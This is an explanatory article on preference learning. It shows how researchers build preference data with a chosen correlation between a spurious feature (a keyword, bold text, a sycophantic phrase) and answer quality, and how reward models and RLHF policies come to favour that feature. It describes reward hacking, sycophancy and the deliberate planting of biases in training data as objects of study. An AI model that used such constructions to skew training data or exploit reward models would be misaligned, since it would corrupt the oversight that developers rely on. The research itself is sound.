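# Deliberately biased preference data: how the correlation between a spurious feature and response quality shapes what a policy learns

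## Preference labels, reward models and spurious features

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response somebody judged better. Developers use this data to train language models that can already write fluently, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing down a rule for good answers. A known weakness of this method is that training can also reinforce an irrelevant property of the text if that property tends to appear in the better answers. To study this weakness, researchers build preference data in which they control how strongly the property correlates with answer quality. They then train a model on the data and count how often the property appears in the trained model's responses.

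Suppose a user asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive during a two-week holiday. One response gives sound instructions (feed it, stir in extra flour, put it in the fridge) but keeps mentioning AI, saying that an AI reminder could help with the feeding and that AI kitchen tools recommend the fridge. The other response never mentions AI and tells the user to leave the jar on the counter and hope for the best. Anyone comparing them will pick the first for its instructions, perhaps while finding the AI remarks odd. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built the main experiment in *Alignment Tampering* from pairs like this, with the word "AI" as the irrelevant property.

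### From a label to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from an existing language model, called the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and here the actions are responses. The developer samples several responses to each prompt and passes them to a labeller, who may be a person or another AI model. With an AI labeller, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but the mathematics is the same. Many developers use both kinds of labeller. According to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA started from 10,000 human-annotated examples, used a language model to judge its early synthetic preference data, and later switched to a reward model because it was more accurate. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each prompt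 for helpfulness and harmlessness, then kept the top and bottom ones as a pair.

The pairs serve to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns a difference in reward into a probability that the labeller picks one response over the other. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

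$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for winner), $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the preference dataset. The reward model is $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the recorded choice has a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

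The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the data therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant for each prompt. Raising the score of every response to a prompt by ten points leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 5.8 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt.

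The loss also depends only on the size of the reward difference, not on which feature produced it. Suppose a toy reward model computes $r = a\,q + b\,s$, where $q$ measures how good the answer is and $s$ is 1 if it mentions AI and 0 otherwise. For the sourdough pair, the reward difference is $a(q_w - q_l) + b$, so raising either $a$ or $b$ lowers the loss. If every pair in the dataset looks like this one, the labels don't determine how to divide the credit between quality and mentioning AI. Separating the two requires pairs that break the pattern, such as one where a good answer that doesn't mention AI beats a poor one that does.

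In the last step the developer optimises the language model itself. The objective is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy under training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial policy. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty: the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the initial one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without a penalty, the policy could drift into strange text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the rewards are least trustworthy.

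A smaller $\beta$ means a stronger push towards reward, so $\kappa = 1/\beta$ measures the optimisation strength. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for this inverse, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means strong optimisation.) Hahm and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ in one of their set-ups, which gives $\kappa = 1{,}000$. This value cannot be compared directly with those from other experiments, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\kappa$.

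Three methods recur in these experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters in small, bounded steps to make high-reward responses more likely. Shapira and colleagues treat it as an approximation to the policy that maximises the objective exactly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward, so a response has a high implicit reward when the policy is more likely to produce it than the initial policy was. Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model's parameters unchanged. N has the same role here as $\kappa$, and a larger N means stronger selection.

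### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a detectable property of a response that is not itself a reason to prefer it, such as a keyword, bold text or a flattering opening. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by dividing the properties of a response into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious features, which can correlate with the preference in the training data but may not once the model is in use.

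Whether a property is spurious depends on the task. The word "AI" belongs in an answer about AI chips, and a numbered list helps in a recipe but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Quality is whatever the instructions ask the labeller to judge, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody observes quality directly, so the labeller's verdict serves as an imperfect proxy.

The bias-quality correlation is the degree to which responses with the spurious feature are also the better ones. "Bias" is the literature's name for the feature and implies no prejudice in the labeller. The correlation is different from the feature's frequency. For example, a keyword that appears in only one response out of twenty can still correlate almost perfectly with quality. Hahm and colleagues vary the correlation by changing how much better the responses with the keyword are. *Preference Learning for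 AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses an ordinary correlation coefficient between two scored properties of the text.

The reward model learns the correlation from mixed pairs, in which exactly one response has the feature. Shapira and colleagues point out that a comparison between two responses that both have the feature, or both lack it, cannot shift the rewards of responses with the feature relative to those without it.

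### The labeller, the reward model and the policy

When a trained model overuses a keyword, the obvious first check is whether the labeller favours it. Matched pairs can test this, because the two responses in each pair have similar content and differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. Hahm and colleagues gave such pairs to GPT-4.1, their labeller, and it chose the version without "AI" in 79.4% of cases, so it did not favour the keyword. Part of that margin may reflect a judgement of quality, since repeatedly working a keyword into a text tends to make it clumsier.

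The reward model they trained on this same labeller's choices had the opposite preference. On 1,000 matched pairs, it gave the version with "AI" the higher reward in 76.9% of cases, with an average reward of 5.84 for versions with the keyword and 5.23 for those without. Because the keyword was correlated with better answers in the training pairs, the reward model learned a preference that its labeller did not have.

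Using a reward model without this preference does not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues took four public reward models that had no connection with their data. On matched pairs, these models favoured the version with "AI" in only 12.9% to 30.3% of cases. But when the same four were used for best-of-N sampling on the policy that had learned to put "AI" into its good answers, the selected responses contained the keyword more often as N grew. One of the four, Skywork-Reward, gave the policy's responses with "AI" an average score of −6.3 and those without it −37.4, because it was scoring quality and this policy's better responses tended to contain the keyword.

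The same symptom can therefore have three sources, each needing a different fix. If labellers like the feature, better instructions help. If the reward model has learned to reward the feature, it needs different training pairs or has to be replaced. Neither fix helps if the policy's better answers happen to contain the feature. In that case, the policy has to learn to write good answers without it.

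Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief, is a case where the labeller's own taste probably does matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an agreeing answer because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They average, over mixed pairs, the log-odds that the labeller prefers the agreeing response, and they interpret a positive result as systematic bias in the labellers. The keyword experiment gives reason for caution about that interpretation, because the same average over the "AI" pairs would be strongly positive even though the labeller mostly rejects the keyword on matched pairs. Matched pairs are therefore needed to tell whether the feature itself influenced the labeller's choices or only appeared more often in the responses that won.

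### Two limits of RLHF

Hahm and colleagues trace the problem to two limits of RLHF. First, a preference label records which response is better but not why. Second, the model being trained generates the response pairs, so the data reflects that model's tendencies.

The lack of a stated reason for each preference does harm even when labellers make no mistakes. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified class of policies, that standard preference learning produces reliance on spurious features even when training uses the whole population of comparisons, so that sampling noise plays no part. In a forum post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they add that this holds even if the preference data match the true merit of the responses perfectly. The proof assumes that the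 model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features and that training moves the weights only a little, which is not literally true of a language model. It is still enough to refute the assumption that more comparisons of the same kind will always remove the problem.

One way to address spurious features is to ask labellers for the reasons behind their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this for simulated robot tasks, though collecting a reason for every pair can be expensive.

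The other limit matters because, unlike data poisoning, it doesn't require anyone to corrupt the dataset. Suppose a model has learned to end thorough answers with a bulleted summary. Honest labellers will choose the thorough answers, and optimisation will then favour bulleted summaries. Each limit can also have an effect without the other. The keyword became more common when Hahm and colleagues trained models without the habit on the skewed pairs, and the trial with outside reward models used no skewed pairs.

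### Why researchers build such data on purpose

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe ordinary preference data as collected opportunistically. Users write their own questions, a model generates two responses, and the users pick one. In such data, many properties of the text are strongly correlated. Complete answers are rarely short, and questions about work tend to get formal replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that rates each response on several qualities. Both are legitimate reasons to prefer an answer, and their correlation could be measured only because the dataset scores them separately.

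No comparable figure is available for most spurious features. Bold text, for example, is easy to count, but there is no measure of response quality that is independent of labellers who may like bold text. If a policy uses more bold after training on ordinary data, the cause could be the labellers' taste, a real association between bold and good answers, or a third property correlated with both. There is also no version of the dataset without the association to compare it with.

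Constructed data makes that comparison possible. The researcher chooses the correlation between feature and quality in one copy of the data, sets it to zero in another, runs the same experiment on both, and attributes the difference in results to the correlation. *RATE* (2024) used this approach to test a way of measuring reward models, resampling real texts so that, for instance, long reviews were more often positive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data with correlations from 0 to 0.9.

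Testing a remedy requires the same control, because showing that a model no longer relies on emojis means testing it on data where emojis don't go with the better response. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues insert emojis so that the safer of two responses usually has more of them in the training data and fewer in the test data. They write that they chose controlled settings so that they could measure the reliance directly.

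This control has drawbacks. Hahm and colleagues trained their policy to associate the keyword with quality, and they leave open whether standard training would produce such an association by itself. Editing the responses can also introduce a new spurious pattern. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models trained on preference pairs with deliberately inserted errors generalised poorly, because they tended to learn the pattern that separates edited responses from originals. Inserting a keyword into half of the responses carries a similar risk, because the reward model may learn to detect signs of the insertion rather than the keyword itself.

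## Building preference data with a chosen correlation

To build biased preference data, researchers choose a feature and set how strongly it correlates with better answers, mostly in one of two ways. In one, they arrange for answers with the feature to be better and have a labeller judge honestly. In the other, they add pairs that differ only in the feature and label the response with the feature as the winner.

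### Choosing the feature

The most convenient feature is one that a program can find by matching strings. Hahm and colleagues count a response as having the feature if it contains the word "AI" or, in separate runs, the brand name Tesla, Nike or Coca-Cola. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied formatting and counted bold words and the markers that open list items. These counts need no judgement, so anyone who runs the same script on the same responses gets the same feature rate.

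An exact keyword count can still include uses the researcher doesn't care about. A model may say "AI" when it introduces itself as an AI assistant, even if it doesn't tend to insert the word into unrelated answers, such as advice about bread. Two models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned without a planted association used "AI" in 10% and 11% of their responses, so a rate of about 10% in such an experiment may be ordinary usage.

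Keywords can't identify some features, such as flattery. For these, Hahm and colleagues gave a language model the response along with the feature's name and definition, and had it judge whether the feature was present. Such a judge makes errors, and even small error rates matter when the feature is rare. Suppose it misses 10% of flattering responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 5% of responses are flattering, it flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, of all responses. If half are flattering, it flags 47.5%, so a tenfold rise looks about fivefold. The errors do more harm if they depend on response quality. If the judge misses flattery more often in good responses than in bad ones, it will distort the measured correlation between flattery and quality, which the researcher is trying to set.

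A fixed phrase can serve as a proxy for a habit such as sycophancy, and its occurrences can be counted exactly. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put "Yes, you are right." in front of some answers and treated the phrase as a sign of sycophancy. This measurement is narrower, because a policy that learned to flatter users in other words would score zero.

Length is easy to measure but hard to change without also changing quality. Wang and colleagues point out how hard it is to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. Cutting half the words usually removes some of the content. Keywords, set phrases and formatting are easier to add or remove without affecting quality.

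If the labeller already favours the feature, its choices also reflect that bias, and the experiment no longer shows what quality alone can do. Bold text is therefore a poor choice with a GPT-4 labeller. Zhang and colleagues measured an 89.5% win rate for the bold version on matched pairs, counting ties as half a win. It also helps if the initial policy seldom uses the feature, so that there is room for an increase. Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-it already used bold text and lists heavily, and for part of their work they switched to a version of Llama 3 that formatted its responses less heavily.

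### Varying the quality gap

In the first design, the feature appears in the preferred responses only because the better answers contain it. Hahm and colleagues first had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For the central training set, it wrote 5,120 answers with the keyword and 5,120 without. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on equal numbers of each so that it would produce each kind about half the time.

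The preference pairs came from this fine-tuned model's responses to 5,120 prompts. In the main experiment, the model used the keyword in about half of its responses mostly when the prompt contained a common phrase. This condition complicates the results and isn't necessary for them. A variant trained without it used the keyword in 48% to 51% of its responses whether or not the phrase appeared, and is the simpler design for anyone interested only in the correlation.

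To get three correlation levels, Hahm and colleagues changed the instructions for writing the answers.

| Level | Answers with "AI" | Answers without "AI" | Requested use of the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Accurate and safe | Unhelpful and harmful | Every sentence after the first |
| Weak | Slightly improved rewrites of the plain answers | The poor answers from the strong level | More than twice |
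| Negligible | Neutral quality | Neutral quality | Every sentence |

At the strong level, both kinds of answer open with a short, useless sentence and run to three or four sentences, so the opening and length do little to distinguish them. At the weak level, GPT-4.1-mini was given the poor answer and told to add the keyword and make a small but clear improvement. If the original was unhelpful or harmful, the rewrite had to stay that way. In one published example, both responses recommend something risky, but the one with the keyword is slightly less harmful. At the negligible level, the instructions for the two kinds of answer are almost identical apart from the keyword.

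This design tests the training method rather than the people or models that supply the labels, because every label is correct apart from any labeller mistakes. It also avoids most traces of editing in the preference data, because the policy generates every response from scratch.

Taking the best and worst of four responses, as Hahm and colleagues did, strengthens the pattern. If a policy uses the keyword half the time, two randomly drawn responses form a mixed pair in 50% of cases, whatever the quality gap. With the best and worst of four, the figure is still 50% when there is no gap, but it rises to 87.5% when every response with the keyword beats every response without it, because the pair is then mixed unless all four responses are of the same kind. A larger gap therefore yields more mixed pairs, and the keyword response wins a larger share of them.

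### Inserting pairs labelled for the feature

Zhang and colleagues added pairs whose label follows the format, without changing the quality of the answers. They began with UltraFeedback, which has several scored responses to each prompt, and kept the 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0. They then deleted every example containing the format under study, so that the remaining data contained no direct evidence about it.

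The inserted pairs came from responses by seven open chat models that used bold text or a list. Each response was paired with a copy stripped of that formatting, and the original was always recorded as preferred. The inserted pairs made up 0.14%, 0.35% or 0.70% of the data, and lists were also tested at 1.40%. Even these small shares changed what the reward models preferred. One mixture contained both formats, with twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, because bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

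The percentages were probably calculated on the full 71,600 pairs, since that gives round counts of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. However, the deletion can remove a large part of the data. In a later experiment in the same paper, deleting all pairs with bold text or lists removed 57% of the base set. That would leave about 31,000 pairs, of which 1,000 would be roughly 3%, so the inserted share may be more than twice the stated figure, though still small.

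Under the toy reward $r = a\,q + b\,s$ from the previous section, when the better answer has the feature, training can lower the loss by raising either $a$ or $b$. In an inserted pair, the two answers are equally good, so the reward difference is just $b$, and training can lower the loss only by raising $b$.

Varying the quality gap tests whether training creates a preference for the feature when a difference in quality could also explain the label. Inserting pairs of equally good responses, with the one containing the feature always preferred, tests how little direct evidence is enough to create that preference. These pairs resemble the choices of a labeller who likes bold text and uses it to break ties. Each label is hard to call wrong because the responses are equally good, but always breaking ties the same way biases the data.

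Moya and colleagues cite work that makes a similar distinction, attributing reliance on spurious features to "mean spurious bias" and "core–spurious correlation". Inserted pairs roughly correspond to mean spurious bias, because they put more of the feature on the preferred side without any difference in quality. The quality-gap design also correlates the spurious feature with a core feature.

Hahm and colleagues combined the designs in one experiment. In 0%, 3% or 5% of the dataset's pairs, the chosen answer contained the keyword and the rejected one did not. The rest were ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. They varied the share, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the answers in each added pair still had a real difference in quality. This is closer to a developer's situation, where a skewed source supplies a small part of a large dataset.

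### A thousand pairs built each way

A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a policy uses the feature in half of its responses, and a researcher draws two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. On average 500 of the pairs are mixed. Let quality follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among responses with the feature and among those without it, and let the average be $d$ higher for responses with the feature. If the labeller always picks the better answer, the response with the feature wins a mixed pair with probability

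$$P(\text{feature wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two responses varies more than either response does alone. The ordinary correlation coefficient between feature and quality is $d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$.

The other design starts with 1,000 pairs that never contain the feature and replaces 7 or 14 of them with inserted pairs. The expected counts are as follows.

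| Construction | Feature-quality correlation | Pairs that are not mixed | Mixed, feature preferred | Mixed, feature rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap $d = 0$ | 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Quality gap $d = 0.5$ | 0.24 | 500 | 319 | 181 |
| Quality gap $d = 1$ | 0.45 | 500 | 380 | 120 |
| Quality gap $d = 3$ | 0.83 | 500 | 492 | 8 |
| 0.7% inserted pairs | 0 within inserted pairs | 993 | 7 | 0 |
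| 1.4% inserted pairs | 0 within inserted pairs | 986 | 14 | 0 |

As the quality gap widens, the response with the feature wins more often. At $d = 1$, a good plain answer still beats a worse one with the feature in 120 pairs, and these are the pairs that can teach a reward model to separate quality from the feature. At $d = 3$, only eight such pairs remain. Even with a gap of half a standard deviation, the response with the feature wins 64% of the mixed pairs, so a correlation that looks weak can leave a clear imbalance in the labels.

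Changing the share of inserted pairs changes the amount of evidence, but the feature still wins every inserted pair. If a reward model scored the mixed pairs by the feature alone, the 380 wins and 120 losses would give a best-fitting value of $b = \ln(380/120)$, about 1.15. Seven wins and no losses have no best-fitting value, because a larger $b$ always fits slightly better. How far $b$ grows then depends on the learning rate and the length of training. A 0.7% share of inserted pairs and a correlation of 0.7 are therefore not on the same scale.

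### Setting the correlation as a probability

Some papers on causal reward models report the correlation as a number. These models are meant to base the reward only on properties that cause a preference, so testing them requires data in which some other property is merely correlated with the preference. The usual method starts from pairs with a known better answer and randomly attaches a fixed phrase to one of the two answers. The labels still mark the better answer, and the researcher controls the correlation by setting a probability instead of asking a writer model for a slight improvement.

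Wang and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but says they are unsure. In 80% of cases, they put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response, and in the other 20%, before the rejected one. The dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they added HH-RLHF data for the initial fine-tuning.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, also included questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They attached the phrase to the preferred response with probability 0.8 when the user was right, and to the rejected response with probability 0.2 when the user was wrong. They therefore added the phrase only to responses that agreed with the user.

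*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to preferred responses with probability 0.8 and to rejected responses with probability 0.2. If the phrase is added independently to each response, some pairs have it in both responses and others in neither.

All three experiments use the value 0.8, but they produce different data. The table below gives the expected counts for 1,000 pairs, assuming that Ng and colleagues' users are right and wrong equally often. The last column gives the correlation coefficient between a response having the phrase and being preferred.

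| Experiment | Phrase only on preferred | Phrase only on rejected | On both | On neither | Odds in mixed pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Ng and colleagues | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 4 to 1 | 0.35 |
| Yang and colleagues | 640 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 16 to 1 | 0.60 |

Two of the datasets have the same correlation, 0.60, but in mixed pairs the response with the phrase is preferred by 4 to 1 in one dataset and by 16 to 1 in the other. The reward model learns the value of the phrase from mixed pairs, so the number of these pairs and the odds within them describe the data better than the correlation does. Readers can't work out either figure if a researcher reports only "80%".

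A stated probability also lets researchers train at one level and test at others. Ng and colleagues trained at 0.8 and tested at eight levels from 0.1 to 0.8, which shows how performance changes as the association weakens. Yang and colleagues built a test set in which preferred and rejected responses each had a 0.3 probability of containing the phrase, so its presence did not indicate which response was better.

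Filtering can also set a correlation, and it leaves each text unchanged. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The test set contained 4,279 examples that broke this pattern. Wang and colleagues filtered Yelp reviews so that, for instance, all the positive ones were about food. Ng and colleagues filtered shoe reviews to associate positive ones with colour and negative ones with size, then tested at eleven levels from 0 to 1.

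These review experiments bear less directly on a policy that overuses a feature, because the ambiance or colour appears in the prompt, as part of the review the model has to classify. In the versions that use preference pairs, the two responses are the words "positive" and "negative", so neither has the feature and there are no mixed pairs. The restaurant experiment used labelled reviews instead of preference pairs. Such data can show that a model takes a shortcut when it classifies reviews, but not whether optimisation would make it mention ambiance more often.

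### Faults of construction

The strong level in Hahm and colleagues' experiment pairs careful answers with ones written to be unhelpful and harmful, an extreme contrast that a developer will rarely find when comparing two responses from the same ordinary model. In the terms of the example above, $d$ is probably very large and few pairs contradict the pattern. The strong level helps show that the mechanism exists, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary data.

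The weak level has a more realistic gap, but both kinds of answer are poor there, while both are adequate at the negligible level. The requested keyword use also drops from nearly every sentence to more than twice per response, then goes back up to every sentence. Any of these changes could partly explain a difference in results between levels. The correlation at the negligible level was also slightly off zero, because the finished pairs favoured the plain answers.

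The levels come from instructions, so they have an order but no scale. What counts as a slight improvement depends on the model that writes the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini may have produced a quality gap of 0.3 standard deviations or of 1.5. Three levels with unknown spacing can show that a weaker association has a smaller effect, but not whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly. To plot a curve, a researcher could have an independent rater score a large pool of answers, then select answers with and without the feature to produce several fixed gaps. Attaching a phrase with a known probability takes less work and also gives a scale, but it only works for features that can be pasted into an existing answer.

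Other properties can change along with the feature. At the strong level, the plain answers urge the user to act without any warning, so the two kinds differ in tone as well as quality. The request for three or four sentences limits differences in length there, but datasets from other sources have no such limit. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 325 words and the others 239. If a researcher asks a model to rewrite answers as lists and the lists come out longer, a reward model trained on them may learn to reward length. Removing the formatting from an existing response, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps the wording the same but can still affect quality. For example, a recipe is harder to follow without its numbered steps.

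Sometimes the feature is not spurious. In the questions that Wang and colleagues describe, the user's suggestion is always correct, so "Yes, you are right." is true and part of a good response. It is not a mistake for a reward model to give it a higher reward there. Ng and colleagues address this by adding users who are wrong, which makes the phrase false in some pairs. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a phrase that carries no information about the answer.

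The initial policy can also learn to use the phrase before any reward model is involved. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the preferred responses, most of which began with the phrase, and they note that it used the phrase by default. Yang and colleagues also started from a model whose training responses each had the phrase with a probability of 0.8. A high rate of the phrase after optimisation therefore doesn't show how much the preference data contributed. Researchers also have to measure the rate before optimisation, and ideally repeat the run with an initial policy that was never trained on the phrase.

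Edited pairs need a separate control because a reward model may learn traces of the editing instead of the feature. Zhang and colleagues made their test pairs by the same process as the pairs they added to the training data, so any such traces would also appear in the test and could look like a preference for bold or lists. Their baseline contains no added pairs, so it can't rule this out. A better control would add the same pairs but label the version without the formatting as preferred in half of them. The traces would still be present, but neither they nor the formatting would predict the label.

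## Checking the correlation and the labeller

The correlation in the finished pairs can differ from the one the researcher planned, because the writer model may miss the requested quality or the policy may use the feature less often than intended. The researcher can measure the correlation by counting the pairs, but needs a separate test on matched pairs to find out whether the labeller favours the feature independently of quality.

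### Counting the pairs

In any preference pair, the feature appears in the chosen response only, the rejected response only, both or neither. Hahm and colleagues set three correlation levels through their instructions to the writer model, and they give the share of pairs in each of these four categories at each level. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| Where "AI" appears | Strong | Weak | Negligible |
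|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 41.21% | 22.56% | 5.74% |
| Rejected response only | 0.12% | 0.66% | 9.21% |
| Both | 3.12% | 2.44% | 2.66% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 74.34% | 82.38% |
| Log-odds in mixed pairs | 5.8 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The reward model can learn about the keyword directly only from the mixed pairs, in the top two rows. If both responses mention AI, or neither does, the keyword term $b\,s$ of the toy reward cancels out of the reward difference, so the pair can provide direct information only about quality.

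The log-odds summarise the mixed pairs in one number, which would be zero if the keyword response won half the time. At the strong level they are $\ln(41.21/0.12)$, or about 5.8, because the keyword response won 343 mixed pairs for each one it lost. At the weak level they are $\ln(22.56/0.66)$, or about 3.5, which means 34 wins per loss. Even the weak level is far more lopsided than the result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made the same count on 2,500 examples from a public collection of preference data. When only one response was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.64.

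At the negligible level, the response with the keyword wins mixed pairs less often than the plain response, with log-odds of $\ln(5.74/9.21)$, about −0.5. If this level also used 5,120 prompts, the plain response won about 472 mixed pairs and lost 294, a difference too large to be due to chance. The level is therefore an imperfect zero-correlation control. If a policy trained on these pairs does not use the keyword more often, one reason may be that the labels favored responses without it. Randomly discarding 178 of the pairs that the plain response won would bring the correlation closer to zero.

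The levels also differ in how much evidence they contain. Mixed pairs make up 41% of the data at the strong level, 23% at the weak level and 15% at the negligible level. A fairer comparison would use the same number of mixed pairs at each level and vary only the odds within them.

The log-odds of 5.8 is imprecise because it depends on a count of only six pairs (0.12% of 5,120). An exact 95% interval runs from about 5.1 to 6.9. Matched studies in medicine have the same problem. *Atopic outcomes in children with Down syndrome*, a pilot study that compared children with their siblings, also takes the ratio of the two counts of discordant pairs, and it uses exact intervals because few such pairs were expected.

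Pooled counts can also hide a few very strong preferences. Shapira and colleagues instead average the log-odds of each possible mixed pair, and they show that rare pairs in which the response with the feature almost always loses can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the response with the feature has a 60% chance of winning in 95% of mixed pairs, and a one in 10,000 chance in the rest. It wins 57% of mixed pairs overall, so the pooled log-odds are about 0.28, but the average log-odds are 0.95 × 0.41 − 0.05 × 9.21, or about −0.08. One label per pair isn't enough to detect this, so it helps to read some of the pairs in which the response with the feature lost.

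### What the full ranking adds

Keeping only the best and worst of four responses exaggerates the association, so the ranking of all four is a useful second measure. GPT-4.1 gave responses with the keyword a mean rank of 1.73, placing 53.1% of them first and 6.9% last. It gave plain responses a mean rank of 2.59, placing 21.8% first and 27.1% last.

Responses with the keyword had a mean rank of 1.73, so on average they beat 2.27 of their three rivals, or 76%. Some of those rivals also contained the keyword, so the win rate against plain responses was higher. In the mixed pairs made from the best and worst responses, the response with the keyword won 99.7% of the time. Most of the gap between 76% and 99.7% probably comes from how the pairs were selected.

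However, the ranks and the four cells can't describe the same responses. The mean rank of all responses has to be 2.5, which is possible only if about 10% of the ranked responses contained the keyword. About 22% of the top-ranked responses would then have contained it, compared with 44% of the chosen responses in the preference dataset. Both measures show a correlation in the same direction, but a reader can't convert one into the other.

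### Testing the labeller on matched pairs

A labeller who likes the feature produces the same four cells as a real quality gap. In the thousand-pair example from the previous section, suppose the labeller adds a bonus $t$ to any response with the feature. The response with the feature then wins a mixed pair with probability

$$P(\text{feature wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d+t}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the average quality gap. A gap of 1 and no bonus gives 380 wins and 120 losses, and so does a bonus of 1 and no gap. The counts depend only on the sum.

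Matched pairs separate the two by bringing $d$ close to zero. GPT-4.1 preferred the plain version in 79.4% of such pairs, so its own taste can't explain why the keyword won so often in the preference data. Hahm and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used, but the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 2.5 with 1,000, so either number would support the conclusion.

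It is safer to conclude from this result that GPT-4.1 has no bias in favour of the keyword than to call it confirmation, as they do, that GPT-4.1 has no keyword bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score stays the same when a change preserves the content and logic of an answer. By that definition, a judge that rejects the keyword version four times out of five is biased against it, provided the pairs are alike in content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. Whether GPT-4.1 is biased by that definition depends on how people would judge the same matched pairs.

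The distinction hardly matters for the main experiment, because a dislike of the keyword works against the result. That dislike may explain the lean at the negligible level, where there was little difference in quality to outweigh it. The table below shows the pattern to expect from three kinds of labeller when responses with the feature are better than those without it, or equal in quality.

| Labeller | Feature's win rate on matched pairs | Log-odds with equal quality | Log-odds with a clear quality gap |
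|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the feature | About 50% | About 0 | Positive |
| Likes the feature | Above 50% | Positive | Higher than from quality alone |
| Dislikes the feature | Below 50% | Negative | Lower than from quality alone |

GPT-4.1 fits the last row, with a 20.6% win rate for the keyword on matched pairs and log-odds of −0.5 at the negligible level. Flattery shows the opposite pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on pairs in which one response was more flattering. The models favoured that response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people favoured it about half the time. If one of these models labelled a dataset built around flattery, its bias would add to any planted correlation.

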